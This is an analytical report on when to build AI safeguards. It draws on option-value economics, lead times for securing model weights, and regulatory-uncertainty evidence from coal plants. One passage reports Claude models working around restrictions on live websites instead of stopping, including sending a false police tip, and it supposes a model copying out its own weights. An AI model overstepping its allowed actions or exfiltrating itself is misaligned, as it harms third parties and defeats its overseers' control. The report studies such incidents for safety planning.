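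The same ratio gives a readiness date for a safeguard. Suppose each year that it stands ready before the need date costs h, and each year that it is missing after the need date costs d. Consider moving the readiness date back by one month. If the need has not yet come, the owner saves a month of h. If it has, the owner loses a month of d. Delay pays as long as the first effect outweighs the second, so the best date is the one at which they balance:

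chance that the need has already come = h / (h + d)

This example uses invented numbers. Interest on a finished $100 million facility is $10 million a year, so h is $10 million if running costs are small. If each year without the facility after the danger arrives costs $90 million, d is $90 million and h/(h + d) is one in ten. The chance that the need date has passed reaches one in ten after one year if that date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, so the facility should be ready then.

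| Ready in year | Expected cost of being early ($m) | Expected cost of being late ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 125.0 |

With a six-month lead time, the developer can wait six months before starting. With a three-year lead time, it should have started two years ago, so its best option is to start now and be ready in year 3. Waiting another year would add $25 million to the expected cost.

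Uncertainty about the lead time moves the ideal start even earlier. If construction is equally likely to take one year or five, the ideal start would be three years ago instead of two.

If there is a 40% chance that the need never comes, and the other 60% is spread evenly over the ten years, the readiness date moves from year 1 to about year 1.7. If the chance of the need ever coming is under 10%, the rule implies not building at all.

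The rule also fixes the date in advance and ignores what the planner learns later. A planner who watches for the need and starts building as soon as it appears is never late by more than one lead time. That planner should start when the chance of the need arriving within the next lead time, given that it has not come yet, reaches h/(h + d). In the example, work should still start now on anything that takes more than a year to build. But a safeguard that takes six months can wait until year 5, because the chance of the need arriving within six months doesn't reach one in ten before then. Quick safeguards are therefore much easier to postpone than the fixed-date rule implies, as long as someone can notice the need.

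A bigger weakness is that h and d are guesses, and Sarma and colleagues describe the dispute over them without settling it. Those who favor preparing for early arrival say that h is small, because a premature testing program leaves behind useful staff and tools, and that d is large, because unprepared governments would face dangerous systems without safeguards. Their opponents say that h is larger than it looks, because it includes applications that companies never developed and start-ups that could not afford to comply, which are hard to count. They add that the fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. For security against dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues side with early preparation and recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also favor building government expertise whatever the forecast.

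This disagreement changes the date by which a safeguard should be ready. The readiness-date rule uses only one point in Lifland's August 2026 range for the automated coder, so it works even though the range spans more than four decades. Lifland saw a one-in-ten chance of the automated coder by June 2027, so someone who thinks being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early should have had the safeguard ready by then. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should have aimed for his median, January 2030.

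The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily with each year of delay. Harm from a missing regulator might build up this way, but a single theft of model weights does all its damage at once.

### How long AI safeguards take

The best-documented lead times are for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the best-resourced state hackers at level 5. The trade publication SecurityWeek quoted the report's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, gave a rough guess that level 5 could take five years of research and development.

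The SL5 Task Force has since tried to shorten the wait. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, one of its leaders said it aimed to make level 5 deployable within three years. The speaker estimated that most leading developers were then finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers.

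The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) deliberately starts with the parts that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware purchases and the organisation's own abilities. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) contains 43 security requirements and sets a goal of reaching security level 5 in 2028 or 2029. Even if the task force meets that goal, level 5 would arrive after 2027. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

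To get around this, the SL5 Task Force (2026) proposes splitting the lead time. It wants developers to finish the slow parts early so that they can reach level 5 "within six months of choosing to do so". A company that has done this can wait for evidence before paying for the rest. Under the readiness-date rule, its early spending has reduced its lead time to six months. That figure is an aim, and nobody has yet shown that a developer can achieve it.

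Chips are among the parts with long lead times. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* advises developers to approach chip makers during facility design, because security features take years to develop and a customer cannot influence a chip's design once it is finished. This is also the closest available evidence on hardware for verifying agreements, such as chips that could show another country how their owner had used them. Such hardware would have to go through the same design process, which manufacturers could not start until governments agreed on what it should measure.

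*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national program of similar length, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, partly to give the government the option of level 5 security. The web version, from the think tank IFP, calls on the White House to coordinate the work over two to three years. The program would need to run that long, but we can infer little from that about when a particular facility would open.

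RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic, concluding that builders can already use proven technology to construct level 5 data centers for inference, which means running trained models. The design splits the system into isolated parts and uses devices that let data pass in only one direction. It removes the need for years of research, but the builder still needs a site, equipment and construction time. Jeon cites a study that measured construction times for industrial plants and found an average of about two years in most industries, though these were ordinary factories. The design also covers only the running of models, while developers create and handle the weights during training as well.

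Together, these figures imply that a level 5 facility takes two to five years from the decision to build. That is at least twice the one-year cut-off in the illustration, so a developer that accepted those numbers should already have started.

A developer that pours concrete before security guidance is final may have to change the building. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was taking comments on a draft framework for AI data center security until 25 September 2026, and the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that regulators have often adopted NIST's earlier publications as expectations. But choosing a site, recruiting staff and most of the talks with chip makers would be useful under any version, so the open draft is a better argument for delaying the last details than for delaying the start.

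There is less evidence on lead times for testing capacity and government staff. Sarma and colleagues say that research programs take years to mature and that a supply of skilled people needs steady investment, but they give no figures for either. They also argue that testers have to examine a model before its release, so the government needs access and expertise before the danger is public. They warn that many of these preparations may not be finished in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, and they recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

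### Measures that need no construction

Some safeguards take effect almost as soon as someone decides on them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

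The suspension needed no building, new hardware or permission from a regulator. The argument for waiting applies almost in full to a measure like this, because its lead time is near zero. A developer has little reason to cut off access a year before there is a problem, since testing becomes less realistic from the first day. It can also restore access later, so little of the loss is permanent.

But that speed depends on systems that the company had already spent time building. Someone had to notice what the models were doing, and that took time. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and disclose it. A company without monitoring could also have cut off access, but it would not have known it had a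 reason to.

The measure also works only when a late response does little harm. The police marked the tip as spam, and the delay did them little harm. If a model had used the same access to send out a copy of its own weights, cutting it off two months later would not have recovered the copy.

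## What if the harm, not the spending, cannot be undone?

The case for waiting comes from investments that may be wasted. If a developer builds a $100 million facility for a law that then fails, it loses $100 million and no more. Environmental economists started from damage that cannot be repaired, such as the clearing of an old forest. They reasoned similarly about uncertainty and new information, but their reasoning often favors building safeguards early.

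### Keeping the choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land whose owner could develop it now or wait, but couldn't restore it once it was developed. Nobody yet knew how much the wild land would be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem in a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

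In an example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, clearing a forest for farmland is worth 80 in this period and 120 in the next, or 200 in all. Keeping the forest is worth 20 in this period. In the next, it will turn out to be worth either 300, perhaps because it holds valuable genetic material, or 40, with even odds.

A planner who compares clearing the forest now, worth 200, with keeping it forever, worth 20 + 170 = 190, will clear it. But the planner could also keep the forest for one period, look at the evidence, and then clear it for 120 if it turns out to be worth 40 or keep it if it is worth 300. That plan is worth 20 + 210 = 230, so clearing the forest now is a mistake.

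The difference between 230 and 190, which is 40, is the quasi-option value, the extra value of an action that keeps future choices open when more information is coming. It differs slightly from the value of waiting, which is 30, the difference between 230 and 200. Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the land. The value of waiting measures how much better preserving is than developing, given that learning will follow.

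Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who ignores information that will arrive later undervalues preservation. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. But later information has no value unless it could change the decision. If the forest were worth at least 130 in the bad case, the planner would keep it either way, and the quasi-option value would be zero.

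There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. A similar ranking seems likely for AI, so a government that has not estimated how much a stolen model could harm others would gain more from doing that than from refining its estimate of quasi-option value.

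### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Doing nothing about pollution can close off choices, whereas the owner of a forest can keep every choice open by doing nothing. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes how nutrients from sewage feed algae in lakes. The algae can persist for years after the inflow stops because the nutrients recycle, and trout may never return if another species has replaced them.

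If an authority treats the sewage and later learns that the lake was never in danger, it can stop. But if it does nothing and the lake passes the point of no return, a treatment plant built afterwards can't bring back the trout. Fisher and Hanemann call this the "sin of omission". By treating the sewage, the authority keeps its choice open, just as a developer does by securing its model weights before anyone steals them.

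The treatment plant also costs money that nobody can recover. Sunk spending is a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act, and most real safeguards involve both. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models a policy that has sunk costs and prevents irreversible damage, and Charles Kolstad and others have also studied the two together. Neither reason always outweighs the other. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes a policy-maker who must watch two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

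In the facility example, waiting a year for the vote was worth $54.5 million more than building at once. Suppose, though, that waiting leaves a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss at the end of the year that the facility would have prevented, such as damage from attacks with a stolen model. The expected loss is $100 million next year, or $90.9 million today. The developer should therefore build now, which is worth $36.4 million more than waiting.

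The break-even chance is 1.2%. For a loss ten times as large, it is 0.12%, or about one in 830. No record of past thefts could show whether the chance is one in 830 or one in 2,000, so for very large losses the answer depends more on judgment than on arithmetic.

Irreversibility matters here because the full loss counts only if nobody can repair the damage. If somebody could repair it for $1,000 million, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $18.2 million and the developer should wait for the vote. The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If only a tenth of the $5,000 million fell on the developer, its own expected loss from waiting would be $9.1 million and it would wait.

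These figures are for infrastructure that can be built instantly. If building takes a year, starting early can't prevent a loss during that year, so the relevant figure is the chance of a loss in the following year.

### Does the promise of better evidence justify caution now?

When scientists expect to know more soon, people should be more careful about all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear a forest. But people usually choose how much of something to do, such as how widely to release a model, and then the prospect of better evidence has two opposite effects. It makes leaving room for a response more valuable, which favors caution. It also means the response will be better aimed, so people will face less risk later and can accept more now.

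In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied decisions about using a good that may cause damage later. They found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence is how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save.

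In the most common formula for attitudes to risk, the condition holds only for people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. Most people would refuse, so under this formula the prospect of better evidence is a reason for them to do slightly less prevention now.

The result depends on being able to respond when the evidence comes. A company can respond by cutting off a model's internet access, for example, but not if the model's weights have already been stolen.

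Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, separate this effect from two other grounds for precaution, irreversibility and a dislike of unknown odds. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic industries. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy even where it would be efficient. The developer that counts only a tenth of the loss illustrates why competition may not produce enough precaution.

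### Slow adoption while harms come to light

Most economists who have applied these ideas to AI have asked how fast society should adopt it, not when to build safeguards. The two questions are connected because slower adoption leaves more time to build safeguards and less damage to undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, an event they call a disaster. If one happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

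yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (loss from being unable to switch back)

- μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful.
- λ is the chance per year that the harm appears, if there is any.
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. Their product is 0.5%, so at first a sector should adopt the technology only if a year's gain is more than 0.5% of the total loss from being stuck. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so μ falls and more sectors should adopt it.

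The table applies their formula to their numbers. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the new one starts out no better, and the yearly damage in a sector that cannot switch back is one to five times the sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is harmful | Sectors that should use it if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use it if it grows 3.8% a year |
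|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

From about the third decade, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. And when growth is high, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their value.

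This result reverses if a sector's output with the new technology exceeds the damage the technology causes there. Faster growth then means that the sector should adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They caution that nobody knows the true parameter values, so the 40 or 60 years should not be taken as a forecast or a target.

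In their model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax set sector by sector could correct both errors. If that is impractical, a regulator could bar the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen and allow the rest.

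### Learning that requires use

All of this depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's stated assumption that people learn about harms at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance that a harm becomes apparent in the first period equals the share of possible uses that have adopted AI, so people learn nothing if nobody uses it.

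Suppose full use of AI brings benefits of 100 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 300. The interest rate is zero. The table shows the share of uses that should adopt AI in the first period, depending on whether people can withdraw it after learning that it is harmful.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, and people can withdraw AI | Learning by use, but people cannot withdraw AI |
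|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the row with a 40% chance of harm, full use without learning loses an average of 20 in each period, so nobody should adopt AI. If people can withdraw it, they lose 20 on average in the first period and find out whether AI is harmful. They then have a 60% chance of gaining 100 in the second period, which makes the plan worth 40. If they cannot withdraw it, full use loses an average of 20 in each period, and partial use is not worthwhile either.

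In the last column, the precautionary argument is weaker but still applies. At 30%, AI looks worth having, but it is better to keep it out of part of the economy because bad news could come too late. At 35%, where AI looks slightly worse than having none, it is still worth trying in almost half of the economy to gain evidence.

Gans's case for speed depends on two conditions. First, the evidence must come from use. If laboratories can find the harm, which he calls lab learning, there is no reason to adopt AI early to learn. If adoption is also irreversible, optimists should delay, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Second, a single period of harm must be bearable. If the damage were 2,000 instead of 300, even a 10% chance of harm would rule out adopting AI, although people could withdraw it after one period.

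Some harms can be studied before a model is released, while others become clear only through use. Gans uses education as an example of learning by doing. Generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn, and no laboratory test could predict the net effect. By contrast, testers can check before release whether a model can write software for cyberattacks. The theft of dangerous weights should also be studied before it happens.

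### Limits that move with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, people learn about a technology by expanding it, which is irreversible, and by letting time pass. A company controls the pace and may know more than the government. It also cares less than society does about harm, or gains more than society does from success.

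They propose that the government work out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and make that path a ceiling. The company may go slower but not faster. The government raises the ceiling as favorable evidence comes in and stops raising it if the evidence turns bad, but never lowers it, because expansion cannot be undone.

The government doesn't need to know what the company knows. If the company chooses to stay below the ceiling, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to wait and see. Since the company worries less about harm than society does, any reason strong enough to slow it down is also strong enough to justify the slowdown for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, across everything the company might learn and however little it cares about harm.

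An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a simple tax on research protects less than a hard limit. In the worst case, the company hears no bad news and stays just optimistic enough to keep paying the tax and continue, whereas a hard limit would stop it.

If the set of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the government would still want to follow at every later date. A government that announced a harsher policy might be tempted to relax it once companies had adjusted, and companies would expect it to do so.

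The proof requires the company to be more willing to expand than society is. If a company captured little of the benefit it created, for example because rivals copied its work, it might expand too slowly, and a limit would not speed it up. If people could reverse the expansion, trying the technology would be less risky, and there would be less reason for a limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. In practice, a government would need testers who can produce the evidence, and it would need the authority to act on that evidence. Both are safety infrastructure that takes a long time to build.

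A limit can help with those lead times. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that harmful technology can become safe over time, as researchers find remedies and governments write rules. This happens more slowly the further the technology has spread. Waiting then gives people time both to learn more about the risk and to reduce it.

### What delay gives up

The objection to any slowdown is that it gives up benefits and may give up evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept part of this objection. In 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the call seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and companies had learned a great deal by building them.

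Three years without harm is weak evidence that a technology is safe if harm would take much longer to appear. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, in which a harm takes 20 years to appear on average, those three years reduce the probability that the technology is harmful only from 20% to about 18%. Someone who expected any harm to appear within a year or two should be much more reassured. What companies learned by building the models is a stronger reason to have continued, and Gans's argument is about this kind of evidence.

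The objection is weaker against safeguards than against pauses. Securing a model's weights takes money and engineers' time, but people can keep using the model and learning from it. A testing team adds to what people know. A pause gives up the benefits of AI for as long as it lasts, and a licensing rule can have the same effect on companies that cannot afford to comply. A government that is unsure whether AI is dangerous can therefore accept Gans's case for using it and still pay for testers and secure storage.

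Gans treats spending to reduce harm in advance as a form of insurance. If people learn by using AI and can withdraw it, this insurance partly replaces learning, because finding a harm is less urgent when it would do little damage. If they learn in laboratories and can't withdraw AI, reducing the harm means more of the economy should adopt it early. On this reasoning, a company that wants to release its models sooner has its own reason to pay for safeguards.

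In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a way to get evidence without full release. A regulator first decides whether to allow an AI system straight onto the market or restrict it to a trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that this reaches the best outcome for society, whereas a tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what they believe.

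Gans points out that his model has a single planner, while in reality governments can learn from AI policies elsewhere, so each has less reason to run its own trials. He expects too little learning overall as a result.

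## Did firms wait when rules were uncertain, and what did it cost?

The models above predict that a firm facing an uncertain rule will put off spending it cannot recover, unless the delay costs more than the waste it avoids. Power companies provide the best test of this prediction. Their equipment is expensive and hard to resell, governments have repeatedly proposed, fought over and rewritten the rules on their pollution, and large American coal plants report their emissions hourly. AI developers have not faced binding rules for long enough to provide similar evidence.

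### Coal plants that waited for a court

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut pollution from power plants in the eastern states. Coal plants already had to hand in one permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and the rule would raise that to two from January 2010. Permits saved from earlier years would still cover a full ton each, so the price of permits rose at once and owners had a reason to clean up early.

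Plant owners could cut their sulfur dioxide emissions in two ways. A scrubber, which strips sulfur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, is expensive to install but cheap to run, and the owner cannot recover the installation cost. Low-sulfur coal costs more to burn but needs little new equipment, and the owner can stop buying it at any time. An owner who did neither could keep buying permits.

Florida, Minnesota and Texas sued, arguing that their plants did little to pollute other states and should not be covered by the rule. For more than three years, plant owners there did not know whether it would apply to them. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas. Dorsey's *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) used the lawsuit as a natural experiment. Plants less likely to come under the rule installed fewer scrubbers and cut their pollution by 13% less on average. Many of them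 switched to scrubbers after the court upheld the rule.

A draft of the same study, *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017), has the raw comparison of rates, in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat.

| Location of boilers | Number | Had a scrubber in 2004 | Emission rate in 2004 | Change by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Minnesota and Texas | 81 | 40% | 0.71 | −0.08 |
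| Other states under the rule | 880 | 15% | 1.41 | −0.33 |
| States never under the rule | 200 | 42% | 0.57 | −0.04 |

Owners waiting for the court behaved almost as though there were no rule. Among boilers that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than those in other covered states. Their owners seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, though the statistical evidence for that is weak. A scrubber takes one to two years to install, and in 2010, just over a year after the ruling, boilers in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to get one. Minnesota had nine boilers left without scrubbers, and none got one in the following two years.

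Plants in the three states were newer and cleaner to begin with, so they had less left to clean up. Dorsey matched each of their boilers with a similar one in another covered state and still found a gap of about 0.1 pounds. Dorsey also found a gap among companies that owned plants both in the three states and elsewhere, and no gap when the same states complied with an earlier sulfur program. But when Dorsey kept only states with similar politics, which dropped three-quarters of the data, the gap stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule during the same years, so owners in the comparison states faced some uncertainty too.

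The published study estimates that uncertainty raised compliance costs by $124 million. Dorsey's January 2017 draft had put the figure at $386 million and the April draft at $252 million, so the estimate is best treated as rough. The April figure is the $333 million that owners in Florida and Texas spent on permits they would not have needed if they had installed scrubbers earlier, minus the $81 million that owners in Minnesota saved by not building scrubbers that turned out to be unnecessary.

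This cost is calculated in hindsight. If the court had released all three states, the same delay would have saved money in each, so the figure doesn't show that owners were wrong to wait in 2006. It also counts the permits owners in Florida and Texas had to buy without subtracting the interest they saved by paying for their scrubbers later. And it leaves out health effects, which depend on where and when the extra pollution fell.

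Owners who could pass on their costs waited less. Some American plants sell power at prices set by a state regulator, who often lets them charge customers for new equipment. Dorsey found that the lawsuit held these plants back only about a third as much as plants selling at market prices, although that comparison rests on Texas alone. An AI developer would be in a similar position to the regulated plants if it sold to a government that reimbursed its security costs.

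### Uncertainty that closed plants

The next big rule for coal plants, on mercury and other toxic pollutants, was contested for longer. The EPA completed it in 2012, and most plants had until 2016 to install equipment or close. Several states sued, and in 2014 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In 2015 it told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) inferred what owners believed during those years from their behavior. Eight states had their own mercury rules, which hardly anyone challenged, so owners there could be nearly certain that they would have to comply. The researchers compared 93 generators in those states with 217 that faced only the federal rule, allowing for differences in fuel prices and costs, to estimate how likely owners in the second group thought enforcement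 was.

| Year | Estimated chance of enforcement, as owners saw it | Generators that installed equipment | Generators that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| 2013 | 74% | 1 | 18 |
| 2014 | 43% | 2 | 7 |
| 2015 | 100% | 9 | 21 |

Owners did the least in 2014, when they were most doubtful, and the most in 2015, when they no longer had doubts and the deadline was a year away. The percentages are imprecise. The 2014 figure could plausibly be anywhere from below 10% to almost 80%, and another version of the model puts it at 30%. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also advise caution about the 100% for 2012, because their method assumes the state rules were certain from the day they were announced, which may not be true.

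They then used the model to estimate what would have happened if everyone had learned in 2012 whether the rule would survive. They held the chance of survival at 79%, the average over the four years, and changed only when people learned the outcome. Owners' profits would have been $1.39 billion higher, or about 2%. But 3% more generators would have been running in 2016, and they would have emitted another 53 million pounds of sulfur dioxide over 30 years, causing between $652 million and $1.776 billion in damage.

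Early certainty raises pollution here because some owners were closing plants out of fear of the rule. Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain this with two generators. For each, the rule has a 50% chance of surviving, complying would cost $200 million, and the owner must decide once and for all whether to close.

| Future profits without the rule ($m) | If the owner decides before the ruling | If the ruling comes first |
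|---|---|---|
| 150 | Stays open, worth 150 − 100 = 50 on average | Closes if the rule survives, worth 75 on average |
| 50 | Closes, because staying would be worth 50 − 100 = −50 | Closes if the rule survives, worth 25 on average |

Both owners gain from an early ruling. The stronger plant becomes more likely to close, since its owner no longer keeps it open in the hope that the rule will be struck down, while the weaker plant becomes less likely to close, since its owner no longer has to decide before knowing whether the rule will stand. Suppose there are one strong plant and nine weak ones. If the owners must decide before the ruling, the nine weak plants close. If the ruling comes first, all ten close if the rule is upheld and none close if it is struck down, so with even odds an average of five close. Natural gas had become cheap by then and many coal plants were close to losing money,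 so the industry had more weak plants than strong ones. If few plants had been near closing, early certainty would have reduced pollution.

The $1.39 billion depends on a weak part of the model, which infers costs from owners' behavior. It estimates that complying with the federal rule cost $883 million per generator, when the average generator earned about $17 million a year. At the $319 per kilowatt that Dorsey assumed, a scrubber for an average-sized generator would cost about $80 million. Some of the gap may be real, because the mercury rule covered more pollutants. But the model counts anything that made owners reluctant to install equipment as a cost. Almost all of the estimated gain in profits comes from lower spending on installing equipment and closing generators, so the gain could be far too large.

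Whether uncertainty raises or lowers harm therefore depends on which step owners cannot reverse. In Dorsey's case that step was building a scrubber, and uncertainty increased pollution in the three states. In the mercury case it was mostly closing, since 69 of the 217 generators closed and only 14 installed equipment. *Economic and environmental costs of regulatory uncertainty for coal-fired power plants* simulated one operator choosing equipment without knowing the future price of carbon permits. It found that the uncertainty could raise both costs and emissions, which is consistent with Dorsey's result.

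If a government takes years to settle an AI law, a developer might put off building a secure facility until it knows the standard. It might also drop a barely profitable product that the law could restrict. Delaying the facility leaves the public less safe, while dropping the product makes people safer only if the product was dangerous.

The 2015 ruling did not end the uncertainty for coal plants either. *8 things to know about the Trump administration’s rollback* (Yates, 2026), a post from an advocacy group, describes the repeal of a 2024 update to the mercury standards.

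### What is a predictable rule worth?

A lawsuit against a rule makes the future harder to predict and also makes the rule less likely. An owner who thinks the chance of a rule has fallen from 100% to 40% has less reason to build, even if waiting would teach them nothing. In the earlier example, a $100 million facility will be worth $260 million next year if the rule passes. At a 10% discount rate, that is $236 million in today's money, so building today loses money on average if the chance of the rule passing is below about 42% (100 divided by 236). The owners of Texas plants that went without scrubbers until 2009 may therefore have been waiting for news, or they may have judged scrubbers a bad investment at the time. Dorsey's data can't separate these explanations, and both also fit the switch to scrubbers after the ruling.

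To measure the effect of uncertainty alone, a researcher has to change it while keeping the expected outcome the same. Past events seldom allow this, but an experiment can. *When Do Firms Invest Green?* (Dolls, Link and colleagues, 2026) added one to a long-running monthly survey of German businesses in February 2026. Of the 2,281 manufacturers invited, all with at least 25 employees, 830 took part. Each firm considered five versions of a project to cut its carbon emissions and save energy. The analysis used 3,937 of the resulting 4,150 choices.

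The versions differed in the average carbon price the firm should expect over the project's life, from €50 to €200 a ton, and in how far the actual price could fall above or below that average, from 0% to 100%. A computer assigned both at random. For example, with an expected price of €100 and a range of 100%, any price between zero and €200 was equally likely. The firm then rated how likely it would be to choose the project, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −5 to +5.

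Higher prices made firms keener, and wider ranges put them off by about as much:

| Expected carbon price | Average rating | Range around the price | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | −0.44 | none | +1.00 |
| €75 | −0.08 | 25% either way | +0.65 |
| €100 | +0.41 | 50% either way | +0.51 |
| €150 | +0.53 | 75% either way | +0.07 |
| €200 | +0.85 | 100% either way | −0.32 |

Each extra percentage point in the price range discouraged investment as much as a drop of about €1.40 in the expected price, so widening the range from 25% to 50% had the same effect as a €35 price cut. Firms were roughly as willing to invest at a certain €50 as at an expected €175 that could fall anywhere between zero and €350. Firms that already paid for their emissions under the EU's trading system reacted about twice as strongly to the price, but made almost the same trade-off between price and certainty as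 other firms.

The experiment shows that uncertainty itself deters firms, which the court cases could not show. Dolls and colleagues' explanation, that firms see value in waiting, is less certain. The firms could only say how likely they were to choose the project. Nobody offered them the chance to choose it later or told them when they would learn the true price, and waiting has no value unless new information is coming. Firms that simply disliked risk would have given the same answers.

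The way the scenarios presented the numbers may have added to the effect. Each one showed how long the project would take to pay for itself at the lowest, middle and highest carbon price. In the reference figures used for those calculations, a project that pays for itself in 6 years at €125 would take 11 years if the price were zero and about 4 if it doubled. A manager who judges projects by payback time would see that a change in price could shorten it by about two years or lengthen it by five, and might reject the project for that reason without considering whether to wait.

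Firms were also describing what they would do, with no money at stake, and almost two-thirds of those invited did not complete the exercise. The result is mainly useful for comparing price with predictability, and that comparison would still hold if firms overstated their enthusiasm evenly. No one has yet checked the result against what the same firms later built.

### When firms expect a reversal

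The German survey also asked whether firms found climate policy credible. Firms that did gave an average rating of 1.44, compared with 0.09 for firms that did not. The gap of 1.35 is about as large as the effect of raising the carbon price from €50 to €200. Firms that saw a high risk of policy reversal responded about half as strongly to higher carbon prices as firms that saw a low risk.

These are correlations, as Dolls and colleagues say of the credibility gap. The researchers could randomize the carbon price but not a firm's trust in its government. A company that already planned to cut its emissions may come to believe in the policy because it has invested, and a company losing money may both doubt the policy and reject every project. The group that found the policy credible was also small, accounting for only about 12% of the choices.

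Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources, but similar laws led to very different amounts of building. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, suspected that investors trusted some states less than others. She looked at states that had passed and then repealed laws opening their electricity markets to competition, since they might also repeal their renewable energy laws. She found that firms invested less in new renewable plants in those states.

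*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011) gives early figures that suggest the size of the effect. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity markets, and 8 later repealed them. Among states with a renewable energy requirement, those that did not repeal a restructuring law added 28 megawatts of renewable capacity a year before the requirement and 204 afterwards. Those that did repeal one went from 45 to 108.

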